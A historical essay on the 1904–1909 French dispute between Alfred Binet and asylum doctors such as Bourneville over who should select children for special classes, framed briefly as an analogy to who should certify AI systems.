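# Binet's dispute with the asylum doctors, and who should certify AI systems

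## What were Binet and the asylum doctors disputing in 1904?

Before a hospital, a bank or a ministry relies on an AI system, someone has to judge whether it is fit for the work. Engineers, auditors, regulators and specialists in measurement all have some claim to make that judgement, and it is not obvious which of them to trust. In 1904 and 1905 the French had a comparable argument about who should judge that a child could not follow ordinary schooling.

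The best-known critic of the existing practice was Alfred Binet (1857–1911), a psychologist at the Sorbonne in Paris. He thought that alienists (the term then for doctors of mental illness, most of whom worked in asylums) sorted such children unreliably. In 1905 he and the psychiatrist Théodore Simon (1873–1961) published a series of graded mental tasks, the Binet–Simon scale, which became the first widely used intelligence test. The leading alienist in the field was Désiré-Magloire Bourneville (1840–1909), who ran the children's service at Bicêtre, a public hospice on the southern edge of Paris. Binet and Bourneville were much closer on the question of school versus asylum than one would think from retellings, which tend to put Binet on the side of the school.

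### Pupils who could not follow the class

Parliament made public primary schooling free in 1881 and primary education compulsory in 1882, through laws named after the minister Jules Ferry. Some of the children who then attended primary school learned almost nothing. Around 1900 the official word for them was "abnormal" (*anormal*). In *Mentally Defective Children*, the English translation of a guide they published in 1907, Binet and Simon listed the blind, the deaf, epileptics, "cripples" and several grades of mental deficiency under this term. They noted that the only trait these children shared was a negative one, their inability to benefit from the usual teaching methods.

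About five thousand blind and deaf children already had places in state institutions or in private schools, most of them religious. Children with a mental deficiency went to an asylum or sat at the back of an ordinary classroom, unless their parents could afford something better. Binet and Simon reported teachers' accounts that some of these pupils never mastered even the elementary course. According to these accounts, teachers forgot the quiet ones and carried on with the lesson, while a single restless one was sometimes said to need more supervision than twenty normal children.

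Alienists divided mental deficiency into grades. By 1904 they had broadly agreed to call the lowest grade *idiot*, the middle one *imbecile* and the one nearest to normal *débile*, which means "weak". Clinicians have since dropped these medical terms, though the first two survive as insults. Henry Goddard, the American psychologist who edited *The Development of Intelligence in Children* (Binet and Simon, 1916), a translation of the papers on the scale, translated *débile* as "moron", a word he coined. Two looser terms were also in use, *arriéré* (backward) and *instable* (restless and unruly). Alienists shared the names of the grades but applied them differently, so one alienist's imbecile could be another's idiot. Binet built much of his case on this inconsistency.

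### Bourneville's campaign

The campaign for special classes came from the asylum rather than from the teachers' complaints. Binet and Simon wrote that Bourneville had "agitated with untiring energy" for special classes in the public schools, and that many doctors and philanthropists had backed him before town councils, learned societies and congresses over some twenty years. They added that nothing had come of it, although Dresden had opened a school for such children in 1867. Their account is good evidence because they disapproved of the alienists' way of diagnosing and had no obvious reason to credit Bourneville with an idea they also supported.

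Bourneville was a politician as well as a doctor. He joined the Paris municipal council in 1876 and sat on the far left of the Chamber of Deputies from 1883 to 1889 (Gateaux-Mennecier, *L'œuvre médico-sociale de Bourneville*, 2003). In his 1876 election address he called for compulsory, free and secular schooling. When he took over at Bicêtre in 1879, the law had no separate category for deficient children, so doctors confined them under the act of 30 June 1838, which Parliament had written for insane adults. Bourneville complained that people treated the act as a police law when it was above all "une loi de bienfaisance", a law of welfare.

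At Bicêtre he separated the children from the adults and built what he called an asylum-school, which combined medical treatment with teaching. He coined the word "medico-pedagogical" for this approach. In 1894 he persuaded a national congress on public assistance to call for a revision of the 1838 law and for a duty to assist "idiot and degenerate" children. He also wanted an asylum-school in every department or region. The authorities did not want to spend money on children they considered useless, and according to Gateaux-Mennecier, this is why he turned to the Ministry of Public Instruction. Classes for the least affected children would replace the hospital services that the Ministry of the Interior would not fund. If she is right, the special class was partly a fallback for him, and he thought of it as an extension of his method at Bicêtre.

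Bourneville (1905) described his service in 1904 in *Recherches cliniques et thérapeutiques sur l'épilepsie, l'hystérie et l'idiotie*. He sorted the children into three groups: those too disabled to take part in school exercises, able-bodied idiots, and a mixed group of improved idiots, imbeciles, backward and unstable children. He thought that other people gave up on the first group far too early. In his view, most "complete idiots", who neither walked nor spoke, could improve, some so much that people would eventually call them merely backward.

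The able-bodied idiots attended what Bourneville called the little school, which enrolled 194 children during 1904. Ten of them moved up to the main school and nine died. Three learned to read fluently and six to feed themselves. One fourteen-year-old, whom the service had classed as a complete idiot, moved up to the main school able to read, write, add, subtract, multiply and divide, and was doing well as an apprentice tailor. Knowing that the administration responded to savings, Bourneville also calculated that regular toilet training spared the laundry more than 9,700 shirts a year.

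None of this proves that the teaching worked as well as he believed. He ran the service, he had no comparison group, and he admitted to picking the worst-affected children as examples to convince the sceptics. But the report is good evidence that he wanted these children taught. One of his cases also complicates the legal picture. An eight-year-old had arrived at Bicêtre after schools had, by his parents' account, always sent him away as a troublemaker who could learn nothing. Binet and Simon wrote that primary schools could not refuse such children, but in practice some evidently did.

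### The Bourgeois Commission

By an order of 4 October 1904, the Minister of Public Instruction, Joseph Chaumié, set up a commission on applying compulsory schooling to abnormal children of both sexes, "blind, deaf-mute, backward, etc." Vial (1993) gives the date and terms of the order in *Un fonds pour l'histoire de l'éducation spécialisée*, an inventory of the archives on these children. Léon Bourgeois (1851–1925), a former prime minister, chaired the commission, and people still call it the Bourgeois Commission.

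Binet, Bourneville and Gustave Baguer all took part in the commission's work. Baguer was a Paris schoolteacher who had taught deaf pupils in his own class before becoming director of the institute for the deaf at Asnières, outside Paris. He took up the cause of backward and unstable children around 1898, and Vial ranks him, after Bourneville, among the first to press the education ministry on their behalf. The commission therefore included a psychologist, an alienist and a teacher, each of whom could claim to know these children.

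Binet entered the dispute as leader of the Société libre pour l'étude psychologique de l'enfant (Free Society for the Psychological Study of the Child), which brought teachers and school officials together with researchers. In 1907 he and Simon named the society and the psychology laboratory at the Sorbonne as French centres of the effort to make education an exact science, an ambition they called a little large.

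The commission began by trying to count the children. It asked Binet and Bourneville to write a questionnaire together for headmasters and teachers, according to *Intelligence test*, Alexandre Klein's 2021 entry in DicoPolHiS, an online dictionary of the politics of health. Binet and Simon reported that the inquiry found scarcely 1 per cent of boys and 0.9 per cent of girls to be abnormal, and they did not believe these figures. Many schools had answered "none", but the headmasters of some of those schools then admitted privately to Binet and Simon that they had several abnormal pupils.

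Other counts came out higher:

| Who counted | Where | Share of pupils |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Headmasters and teachers, by questionnaire | France | About 1% |
| A headmaster, Vaney, with an arithmetic test | Two districts of Paris | 2% backward; about 4% if one adds the unstable |
| Alienists and school medical inspectors | Bordeaux | 5.17% of boys |

Binet and Simon settled on about 5 per cent. The figures show that the government could not plan classes until somebody decided what counted as abnormal and how to recognise it. Because they come from different places and rest on different definitions, they do not show that two examiners would have disagreed about the same child.

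Klein writes that the commission, disappointed with the census, asked Binet to remedy the situation, and that the scale was the result. In Binet and Simon's 1905 account, the commission ruled that no child should leave the ordinary school for a special class without a pedagogical and a medical examination. It did not feel obliged to settle how to conduct the examination, which questions to ask or how to compare the child with normal children. Its task was "a work of administration, not a work of science". Binet and Simon wrote that it had seemed useful to them to supply a guide, which suggests that they volunteered rather than being asked. Their account is earlier and first-hand, so it probably deserves more weight, though they could still have received an informal request.

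Bourgeois, at least, did not mind. He wrote the preface to the French original of Binet and Simon's guide, *Les enfants anormaux* (1907).

### Where to teach the children, and who should choose them

Klein sums up the issue at the turn of the century as a choice between teaching the children in asylums, as Bourneville had done at Bicêtre, and teaching them in special classes within state schools, as Binet and Simon advised. This treats two separate questions as one, because where the children should be taught does not settle who should decide which children they were. A person could want every special class inside a state school and still want a doctor to choose the pupils.

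Berry (1912), in *Review of: Les Classes pour Enfants arriérés*, recalled that the government had asked the commission how best to apply the compulsory schooling laws to abnormal children, with particular attention to the types of schools and classes they needed. Binet and Bourneville agreed about where most of these children should be taught. Bourneville had asked for classes in public schools long before 1904. Binet and Simon accepted the asylum for idiots who could not feed themselves and for severe nervous disorders such as epilepsy, where a child needed the doctor more than the teacher. The special class was for children too weak for the ordinary school but not weak enough for the asylum.

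The remaining disagreement about placement concerned the most severe cases, and the two sides held the reverse of the positions the usual story suggests. Binet and Simon thought that idiots of the lowest grade were very seldom educable and left them to the hospital. Bourneville, the asylum doctor, was teaching them to walk, to dress and occasionally to read. Gateaux-Mennecier describes many of Bourneville's medical colleagues as reluctant or openly hostile when he raised the subject of these children.

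The second question was harder because it affected the standing of professions. A *gatekeeper* is a person or body that decides who or what gets in. Bourneville was one quite literally. In 1904, twelve patients he considered absolutely incurable spent their days in a basement room fitted out for them. His service examined them from time to time and moved any who seemed to have stopped declining back up to the lowest class of the main school. Those who relapsed were sent back to the basement.

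*Jurisdiction* is a profession's recognised right to do a kind of work and to exclude others from it. French doctors had won a large jurisdiction in 1892, when they gained a legal monopoly on medical care. Bourneville had fought over jurisdiction for much of his career, mostly against the nuns who nursed and dispensed medicines in the Paris hospitals. He accused them of practising medicine and pharmacy illegally, and he founded schools to train lay nurses to replace them. He wanted these nurses to be competent and devoted to the doctor. Given this history, he was unlikely to imagine a "medico-pedagogical" class without a doctor in authority over it.

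Headmasters could send a troublesome boy home, but nobody recognised them as experts in telling deficient children from normal ones. In 1904 the alienists, or asylum doctors, had a better claim to that expertise. They had described the conditions, named the grades of deficiency and signed the certificates that admitted children to asylums. The special class threatened their claim because its pupils would come from schools, where alienists had no customary authority and most children did not look ill.

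Psychologists had hardly any jurisdiction to defend, but they had something to gain. Pinell (1995), in *L'invention de l'échelle métrique de l'intelligence*, argues that a social demand on psychology arose independently of Binet, and that Binet and his network turned it into a problem for experimental psychology. Binet and Simon wrote openly in 1907 that scientists who had not left their laboratories in fifty years, psychologists among them, were starting to take part in practical affairs. Binet therefore had a professional interest in the answer, as the alienists did, but that does not mean he was wrong about their diagnoses. Simon was a doctor and made the same criticism, which makes it hard to read the dispute as one profession attacking another.

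## Why did Binet think doctors should not select the children?

A child placed in a special class by mistake would carry the record of it, and Binet and Simon wrote in 1905 that belonging to such a class could never be a mark of distinction. They also feared that frequent mistakes would ruin the reputation of the new classes. In the first of three articles that year in *L'Année psychologique*, the journal Binet edited, they complained that alienists diagnosed mental deficiency badly. In the fourth chapter of their 1907 guide, they argued that selecting the children was not a doctor's job at all. This was a larger claim, because a ministry could fix bad diagnosis by training the doctors better.

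### Four labels for one child

The first evidence came from Dr Blin, a physician at the Vaucluse asylum outside Paris, who complained in 1902 that children reached its colony with contradictory certificates. One child was an imbecile on the first certificate, an idiot on the second, *débile* on the third and a "degenerate" on the fourth. Damaye, Blin's former house surgeon, added that anyone who looked through a few folders at the colony would collect almost as many diagnoses. Binet and Simon thought he exaggerated a little. The child's first three labels cannot all be right, but Binet and Simon might have discounted the fourth, since their second article treated degenerates as a separate group, people with obsessions, impulses or bouts of delirium.

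They then went through Bourneville's diagnoses of patients leaving Bicêtre. Over four years the admissions office had sent him more than thirty children as *débiles*, and only two had left under that label. They wrote that nothing could show the confusion more clearly. But a child could also lose the label because Bourneville hardly used it, even if the doctors agreed about what the child could do. His published classification, which they reprinted a few pages later, had six classes, and he called none of them *débile*. The nearest was "slight imbecility".

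In 1907 they described a much better comparison. Doctors at Sainte-Anne, Bicêtre, the Salpêtrière and Vaucluse had written certificates for the same children within a few days of each other, and Binet and Simon compared several hundred of them. Children do not change grade in a few days, so any differences had to come from the doctors. Binet and Simon reported that the certificates "looked as if they had been drawn by chance out of a sack".

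They printed no table and did not say how often two doctors had agreed, so nobody can tell from the book how bad the problem was. If doctors had assigned three labels at random and equally often, two certificates would still have matched a third of the time. The true figure could have been close to that or closer to, say, 70 per cent. The finding is still believable, partly because Blin had noticed the same thing independently.

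### Bad words or bad examinations?

Binet and Simon themselves raised the objection that physicians disagree in every branch of medicine. They answered it by separating three possible causes of disagreement. Some doctors might be incompetent. Doctors might use the same word in different senses. Or they might describe the symptoms so loosely that each one examined the child in his own way and weighed the findings differently.

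Binet and Simon put most of the blame for the contradictory diagnoses on the way alienists examined children. In their account, an alienist took an overall impression of the child and diagnosed "by instinct", and very few could have named the sign they used to tell one grade from the next. Binet and Simon set incompetence aside as a failing of individuals. They thought most people blamed the vocabulary, and they partly agreed, since the leading alienists each had their own classification. But the doctors who wrote Blin's certificates had all used the same terms and still contradicted each other.

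Binet and Simon found Bourneville's definitions easy to criticize. He had written that attention was "fugitive" in profound idiocy and "fleeting" in imbecility, and they could not see the difference. He also wrote that imbeciles had "limited language", and they remarked that very many peasants did too. They admitted that experienced alienists could judge a child very quickly. But no alienist could say how many years a backward child was behind a normal child of the same age, and diagnosing the mild cases in the schools depended on knowing this.

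In 1907 Binet and Simon explained the contradictions differently, attributing them "in great measure" to ill-defined terms. They said all the trouble would disappear if doctors adopted their definitions. An idiot was a child who never learned to communicate by speech, and an imbecile one who never learned to do so in writing, provided that the cause was weak intelligence and not, for example, deafness or a paralysed arm. Two years earlier they had called a similar explanation, based on vocabulary, insufficient. The two positions are closer than they look, because definitions of this kind also specify what the examiner should check. But the 1907 explanation weakens the case for taking the choice away from doctors, because if clear definitions would end the disagreement, an alienist could apply them as well as anybody else.

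At least one asylum doctor, Blin, was already trying to improve diagnosis. He had drawn up a fixed list of questions on twenty topics, including the child's name and family, the parts of the body, ideas of time and military service, and Damaye had tried it on 250 patients at Vaucluse. The examiner gave each topic a mark from 0 to 5. Binet and Simon called the method more precise than anything before it, but they also criticized it. The examiner still marked each topic on a general impression, so a colleague might give 4 where he gave 5, and Blin and Damaye had not asked colleagues to mark the same answers. Every topic counted equally, however hard it was. The total also did not show how far a child was behind others of his age. These are good criticisms, and Binet and Simon designed their own scale to meet the last of them. But Blin and Damaye, like Simon, were asylum doctors, so much of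 the case against the asylum doctors' diagnoses came from within their own profession.

### The director's interest

Binet and Simon thought the only way to know whether six years in an institution had done a child any good was to compare the certificate of entry with the certificate of discharge. The comparison meant little when two different doctors had written them, because a child who had really improved might go in as *débile* and come out as an imbecile. They said they were accusing nobody, but they thought a doctor who wrote both certificates and also ran the institution might unconsciously rate patients low on arrival and high on departure, which would make his methods look good.

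In 1905 this was only a suspicion, and the one set of figures they had does not fit it. A director who exaggerated his results would have discharged more *débiles*, the highest grade, than he admitted, but Bourneville discharged far fewer.

They tried to do better in 1907 with four of Bicêtre's annual reports. Among the boys who had left, Binet and Simon could not find a single one whom the hospital had marked as worse, although a third of them had epilepsy, which in their experience led to mental decline when the fits kept recurring. They concluded that medical or teaching "optimism" had turned decline into "stationary", and so they distrusted the word "improved" as well. They then recounted the improved boys by stricter and stricter rules:

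| Whom they counted as improved | Boys | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marked improved and returned to their families | 58 of 290 | 20% |
| Only those marked "very much" or "notably" improved | 18 | About 7% |
| The same, without the epileptics | 7 of 216 | 3 to 4% |

They had not examined any of these boys for the purpose. They reduced the figure from 20 per cent to 3 or 4 per cent solely by deciding which labels to believe, and the text gives the number of boys who had left as 240 in one place and 290 in another. It is suspicious that no boy was marked worse, but this does not show how much the other labels were inflated.

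At the girls' school at the Salpêtrière, by comparison, the headmistress, Madame Meusy, kept a file on every pupil and followed the girls after they left. Of 117 who had left in four years, 20 had improved, 20 were doubtful and 17 had died. The other 60 had gone on to asylums for adults, and Binet and Simon counted all of them as having got worse. That rule is harsh, since even a girl who had learned to dress herself would count as a failure if she moved to an adult asylum because she had grown too old for the school. Meusy had as much reason as any doctor to want good results, and it saddened her to admit how many girls had gained nothing, but she recorded it anyway. An interest in the outcome makes a biased record more likely, but people with the same interest can keep very different records.

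This was also an argument against letting directors of any profession judge their own results. Binet and Simon seem to have recognized this, because they wanted the new special classes to keep the same precise notes when children entered and left, as a shopkeeper keeps accounts. People now raise the same worry about auditors paid by the companies they audit.

Binet and Simon were just as suspicious of parents. A father who wanted his son to stay in the ordinary school would insist that the boy understood everything. If he wanted free board and lodging in an institution, he might coach the boy to seem deficient. This was an indirect reason to distrust the doctors' selections, because Binet and Simon believed that doctors in the clinic listened a great deal to the parents and scarcely looked at the child.

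Binet also had something to gain. In 1905 he and Simon wrote that the psychological examination required great skill in experimental psychology, that nobody could learn it from the printed instructions alone, and that anyone who wanted to use it should come to their school. In 1907 they wrote that many people defended the doctor's role because they had "interests to maintain of a pecuniary nature". They did not name these people, give any evidence of their financial interests, or mention that a new examination would create work for psychologists.

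### Doctors and ordinary children

Binet and Simon came closest to excluding doctors when they argued that doctors lacked the right experience. They asked their readers to imagine a doctor sent into a school of 300 pupils to find the abnormal ones by strictly medical methods. They thought he would be at a loss, because nothing in his practice had prepared him for it. Parents came to him with a child they already knew to be "not like others", usually a severe case that any sensible person would have noticed. The doctor listened to them, checked a few points and put their diagnosis into technical terms. He never had to work out whether the child was six months or a year behind, because the parents did not ask him that. They wanted to know whether some medicine would help.

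They then considered a boy of nine who, after three years at school, was still working with children of seven. A doctor asks him his name, his age, his parents' address and the date, and perhaps gets him to read or count. The boy answers quietly and correctly. The doctor has no grounds for overruling the teachers, because he does not know, to within two or three years, what a normal child can do at a given age. They wrote that he had no more experience of this than anyone else.

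This account of an asylum doctor's working life is plausible, but Binet and Simon offered no data for it. In 1905 they said it would be most interesting to make a physician pick the abnormal children out of a mixed group, and they predicted many errors. Two years later they still had not reported such a trial.

The argument would also rule out teachers and psychologists. At the end of the previous chapter, Binet and Simon had defended their tests by challenging any inspector or teacher to say at what age a child should be able to answer a particular question, and predicted that he would not know. Teachers at least saw ordinary children every day, but they made mistakes too. For a special class, they had sent one eleven-year-old boy whose answers were so far above the others' that Binet and Simon returned him to the ordinary school. He came from the country and had not started school until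 he was ten. Psychologists had only just begun to find out what was normal, and the norms in the 1905 articles came from about fifty children.

Not all doctors were asylum doctors. School medical inspectors examined ordinary pupils, and some of them, together with alienists, had made the Bordeaux count, which Binet and Simon called "most careful" and trusted over the headmasters' much lower one. Binet and Simon did not say how the doctors had made the count, and teachers may well have helped. But it is odd that they trusted doctors to count the abnormal children in a city's schools while arguing that a doctor could not find such children in a single school.

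### Heads, ears and faces

Many people believed that a doctor could see deficiency in a child's body, even if he could not judge the child's schooling. Medical books were full of "stigmata of degeneration", physical oddities such as misshapen ears, a narrow palate or a lopsided skull. Binet and Simon complained that hardly anyone had looked for these signs in normal children. Similarly, the Belgian doctor Ley had found that 42 per cent of the fathers of abnormal children showed signs of drunkenness, but nobody knew the figure for other fathers of the same class.

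They did have comparisons for height and head size. For each age, they set a limit below which abnormal children became relatively common. Of 100 children at Bicêtre, a third fell below the limit on more than one measurement, compared with none of 120 primary school pupils. But the Bicêtre children were severe cases. When a helper measured 38 backward boys from the Paris primary schools, only 4 fell below both limits for the head.

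A single measurement identified more of the boys but also picked out far too many ordinary pupils. Eleven of the 38 fell below the limit for head length, and so did 16.3 per cent of ordinary pupils. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 boys in a school district are abnormal, roughly the share Binet and Simon thought likely. At these rates, the limit would pick out about 14 of the 50 and about 155 ordinary boys.

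Their test of the stigmata, in the 1907 book, was smaller. They quickly examined the heads of 58 ordinary schoolchildren and of 9 children in a special class, and counted the oddities:

| Stigmata found | Schoolchildren (58) | Special class (9) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40 | 0 |
| One or two | 17 | 2 |
| Three | 0 | 4 |
| Four | 1 | 0 |
| Five | 0 | 3 |

Binet and Simon concluded that stigmata differed between the groups but should never be fundamental to diagnosing an individual, since some normal children had them and two of the nine abnormal children had hardly any. Their data support the doctors more than this conclusion does. A rule of "three or more" stigmata would have identified seven of the nine and wrongly flagged at most one of the 58, a child Binet and Simon called "certainly defective".

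They had themselves given a good reason to distrust the result. A doctor who expects a child to be abnormal, they wrote, will find an attached ear lobe and say that it was just what he expected, but will ignore a similar oddity in a child he believes to be normal. In 1905 they had recommended counting stigmata without knowing which group each child belonged to. They did not say that they had done so here, and they counted the oddities without measuring them. One group had only nine children, so a few generous judgements could have produced the gap. The measurements of the 38 boys are firmer evidence for the conclusion.

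The photograph trials were Binet and Simon's only direct comparison between doctors and teachers. For the first trial, in 1905, Bertillon (presumably Alphonse Bertillon, who ran the Paris police's identification service) photographed about a hundred abnormal pupils and about fifty normal ones. A Paris schoolteacher, Madame Rousson, showed the pictures to some seventy people and asked them which children were normal. Teachers were right 80 per cent of the time, and Binet and Simon thought the errors insignificant. But two thirds of the children were abnormal, so a judge who saw the whole collection and called every child abnormal would have scored about 67 per cent.

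In 1907 Binet and Simon described a trial with sixty photographs in which the doctors who took part did worse than the schoolmasters. They did not say how many doctors there were or how much worse they did. They also told of passing the photographs round at a commission meeting, where an unnamed alienist was wrong as often as the members who knew least about medicine.

The trial deprived doctors of the evidence they normally used, which was the parents' account, the child's history and the child in person. It measured skill at reading faces, which some alienists had already disclaimed. Shuttleworth in England and Jules Voisin at the Salpêtrière had both warned that the faces of severely affected children were deceptive. If the teachers really were better at reading faces, they were better at forming instinctive impressions, and Binet and Simon had criticised the alienists for relying on those.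 Binet and Simon did see this difficulty, and said that judgements of appearance depended too much on the individual judge to be usable.

In 1905 Binet and Simon imagined a physician who would diagnose from bodily signs alone, without trying to judge the child's intelligence. They called this an "improbable hypothesis" and used it to work out what each method could contribute, which is reasonable. But the argument shows only that a physical examination cannot replace an examination of the mind, and few asylum doctors would have denied that.

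### Did the doctors answer?

A direct reply from an asylum doctor is hard to find. In *Sur l'épilepsie, l'hystérie et l'idiotie*, his report on the year 1905, Bourneville (1907) still sorted the children at Bicêtre into three main groups, as he had the year before. This suggests that the criticism had not changed his routine, though there had hardly been time for it to do so. The closest thing to a medical defence is the argument Binet and Simon wrote for their opponents, that all diagnosis is uncertain.

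Binet and Simon thought doctors claimed the field without doing much in it. They wrote in 1907 that when abnormal children were mentioned, doctors said "That is our business" and then paid very little attention to the subject. Teachers and school officials encouraged them. When Binet and Simon explained to educationists how hard the examination was, they usually replied that this was for the doctor to deal with. Binet and Simon were therefore partly fighting other people's deference to doctors, and they remarked that the public believed doctors were infallible, though doctors themselves denied it.

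Some doctors helped Binet and Simon. According to DicoPolHiS, they developed the scale partly on patients in Jules Voisin's service at the Salpêtrière. Binet had also measured heads in Bourneville's own service at Bicêtre. Their rule of thumb for teachers was that a child two years behind despite regular schooling was abnormal. The rule grew out of pamphlets by Dr Demoor and his colleagues, who already used a two-year criterion to admit children to a special school in Brussels. W. B. Drummond, who later translated the 1907 book into English, was an Edinburgh physician.

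### What Binet left to the doctor

At the end of the second 1905 article, Binet and Simon ranked three ways of examining a child. The psychological method, their own, was almost certain to reveal signs of deficiency. The pedagogical method, which compared what the child had learned with what other children his age knew, gave probable signs. The medical method gave only possible signs, and only in some cases. They published this ranking before anyone else had tried the scale.

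They still wanted a role for the doctor, and they criticised German special schools where, they said, schoolmasters ran everything high-handedly. The doctor's work began once the teachers and the school inspector had picked out the children. He first had to find the children who were ill rather than deficient, such as a child in the early stages of a mental illness, or one whose parents gave him alcohol. Then he looked for the few conditions that medicine could improve. Cretinism, which results from an underactive thyroid, responded to some extent to sheep thyroid. Adenoid surgery could restore hearing and attention, sometimes enough for the child to return to the ordinary school.

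The doctor also tested sight and hearing and checked whether the child was fit for manual work. Epilepsy needed particular care because some attacks caused only a moment's pallor and a dropped pen. Parents often missed these attacks, and teachers might punish the bad temper that came before or after them. No teacher could make such diagnoses, and Binet and Simon said plainly that nobody could take the doctor's place in this work.

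Binet and Simon wanted the doctor's form to be short. Other countries used almost interminable forms, and the two wrote that doctors who were asked to do too much would do nothing. The compulsory part of their own form covered illness, the senses, movement, epilepsy and instructions for the schoolmaster. They put head measurements, stigmata and family history, which many people thought revealed deficiency, on an optional second page. The inspector would decide on each child and ask the doctor and the head of the special school for their opinions. Binet and Simon did not expect the doctor to reject a child often.

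## Who gained the authority to decide in France?

People often describe the Binet–Simon scale as the means by which psychologists took over from psychiatrists. A 2014 blog post, *An interdisciplinary struggle (who's licensed to diagnose what)*, gives a clear version of this story in its summary of *Sick? Or slow?*, a 2013 paper by Serge Nicolas and four colleagues. According to the post, the psychiatrists on the Bourgeois Commission wanted the authority to decide which children were abnormal and to move them into classes inside psychiatric hospitals, while Binet thought the children were slow rather than sick. In this account, his work gave psychologists a legitimate role in schools and limited the psychiatrists' power to remove pupils. One of the paper's authors thanked the blogger for covering its major points, so the summary is probably fair.

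In 1909 Parliament gave the decision to a board of two educators and a doctor. At least on paper, this gave schools more authority relative to the asylums. Psychologists had had a method since 1905, but France had no school psychology service until 1945.

Psychiatrists also had less to lose than the story implies. They had no power to take a pupil out of a primary school, and legally nobody else did either. In a speech of March 1908, which Vial printed in her inventory, the primary school inspector Jeannot complained that neither teachers nor the school authorities had any legal means of sending a child home, even one who plainly could not learn by ordinary methods. He said that the army examined its conscripts and then assigned them to the infantry, the cavalry or the auxiliary services, or excused them, while the primary school had to take every child between six and thirteen. The power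 to move a child was therefore largely new, and Parliament had to decide who should have it.

### From the commission to the law

Binet and Simon published the scale while the commission was still sitting, but the law took almost four more years.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 4 October 1904 | The education minister sets up the Bourgeois Commission |
| 1905 | Binet and Simon publish the scale, and a psychology congress in Rome hears about it |
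| End of 1905 | The commission finishes its work |
| February 1907 | The first public special class opens, in the rue Lecomte in Paris |
| 13 June 1907 | Aristide Briand, now education minister, puts a bill before Parliament |
| By November 1908 | The Chamber of Deputies passes a reduced version |
| 11 February 1909 | The Senate adopts the first 14 articles at first reading |
| 15 April 1909 | The bill becomes law |

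The commission recommended special classes and separate special schools outside the asylums. Klein writes in DicoPolHiS that Briand took up the recommendations unchanged. Jeannot gave more of the credit to Gasquet, the ministry's director of primary education, who had sorted the commission's decisions, lightened them and combined them into a bill, which suggests that the recommendations were edited a fair amount.

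The Chamber then cut the bill further. Baguer, the schoolteacher on the commission, listed the cuts in November 1908 in letters to Bourgeois and to Paul Strauss, the senator who had been the commission's vice-president. The deputies had left out the blind and the deaf, whom another deputy was to cover in a separate report. They had also dropped a provision that would have let teachers working in the asylums keep their standing in the state teaching service, and removed the article that would have let the state help towns and *départements* pay for new special schools.

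The loss of the building grants mattered most in the large towns, which in Baguer's view were the only places that felt a need for special schools. An 1885 law already barred all of them from state grants for school buildings. In towns of more than 150,000 people, the state also paid far less than the real cost of the teachers, so the town bore the whole expense of any additional class. Baguer still thought the bill was worth having, because it established that the education ministry would teach abnormal children. He told Bourgeois that it might be the wrong moment to ask for more.

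Two weeks later he asked for more, sending Strauss material for the Senate's report on the bill and a case for restoring the grants. He had it copied on only one side of the paper so that Strauss could detach the parts he wanted to use without recopying them.

Theodor Heller, who followed the debate from Vienna, named Bourgeois, Strauss, Gasquet, Charlot and Baguer as the law's authors in *Ein französisches Hilfsschulgesetz* (Heller, 1909). He listed neither Binet nor Bourneville. Heller was relying on news from France, but Vial came to a similar view from the drafts Baguer had kept, and gives Baguer a major part in writing the texts that went through Parliament between 1906 and 1914.

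Heller also translated the Senate's version of the first two articles. Special classes attached to public elementary schools would take children from 6 to 13. Separate special schools could keep them until 16, teach them a trade and provide boarding, especially for severe cases whose families could not bring them up at home. All of this depended on a request from the commune or the *département*, so the law did not require anybody to open a special class.

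### Two educators and a doctor

Accounts differ on whether the commission's plan for choosing the children ever became law. Some say it did not, but Binet and Simon wrote in their 1907 guide that the membership of the examining board had been "determined by statute". There was no such statute in 1907. In their first chapter they called the commission's scheme a bill, and they began the chapter on the board by looking ahead to when legislation would provide special schools. They were probably describing the bill loosely, though Drummond's English version, published in 1914 when the law was in force, may also be too strong here.

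Article 12 of the law of 15 April 1909 gave a board the authority to decide which children the public primary schools could not admit or keep. The board consisted of the primary school inspector, the head or a teacher of a special school, and a doctor. It could authorise these children's admission to a special class or a special school, and it had to invite a representative of the family to the examination. The central recommendation therefore became law, with the board Binet and Simon had described, although Parliament had dropped other parts of the scheme.

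The three seats closely match the commission's rule that a child needed a pedagogical and a medical examination. The inspector and the head of the special school could judge the child's schooling, and the doctor could judge his health. Nobody sat on the board for the psychological examination, which Binet and Simon had added themselves. They wrote in 1907 that selection called for the experience of teachers, doctors and psychologists. But when they described a board without a psychologist, they criticised its lack of a prescribed method and did not mention the absence. They also put their intelligence tests in the chapter on the pedagogical examination, so an inspector could adopt the method without giving up his seat to a psychologist.

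The alienists gained less than doctors in general. Article 12 required a doctor but did not specify what kind, so a school medical inspector or a local practitioner could serve as well as an asylum physician. The medical profession thus gained a legal role, for the first time, in deciding where a child went to school. But the doctor shared the decision with two people from the schools, and the alienists had no special claim to the doctor's place, even though they had named the grades of deficiency.

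Binet and Simon were more worried by the lack of a method. Neither the bill nor Article 12 specified how the board should examine a child. They did not expect this to trouble the examiners, because they thought an authorised committee always manages to do something. They wrote, "Tell the jury to find defective children, and they are sure to find them", and questioned only what the selection would be worth.

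Binet and Simon had a good example of the effects of a vague official definition. The circular for the commission's census defined abnormal children as those who could not acquire "the average elementary instruction" by the usual methods. They pointed out that, read literally, this made half the children in France abnormal. One Paris school reported 25 per cent of its pupils as abnormal, and another in the same neighbourhood reported none. Bédorez, who directed education in the Seine *département*, remarked drily that this gave an average of 12 per cent.

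Klein states that the commission asked Binet for the scale, but this does not fit Binet and Simon's own account. The lack of a prescribed method also counts against it, since the bill would probably show some trace of a test that the commission had ordered and approved. Klein infers that the commission was satisfied with the scale because it completed its work at the end of 1905, but a commission can finish for many other reasons. An official request for the scale is therefore unlikely, and the law certainly did not adopt it.

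Parents had more power in practice than the board's membership suggests. Binet and Simon thought it unwise to use legal force against them, which in effect left parents a veto. They wanted teachers and inspectors to persuade the parents, especially the mothers, and never to use words such as "idiot" or even "abnormal". The school should present a place in a special class as an advantage or a favour. It should also avoid asking for consent too formally, because parents would then think they were granting something, and many would refuse.

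### What historians disagree about

*Sick? Or slow?*, as the blog post reports it, is right that the new classes belonged to schools and that psychiatrists did not control them. It is less convincing on what the psychiatrists had wanted, since Bourneville, the best known of them, had himself campaigned for classes in public schools. Binet "legitimized" psychologists in the sense that he gave them a respectable technique and an argument for using it, but he did not get them any legal standing, and the law would have worked the same way if no psychologist had ever entered a school.

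Pinell mainly asks how the scale came to be invented. Besides the social demand and Binet's network, he points to the new field of experimental psychology and to habits of thought from Binet's earlier work. This explains the invention persuasively without requiring that the commission ordered it. But it leaves open who would use the scale and with what authority.

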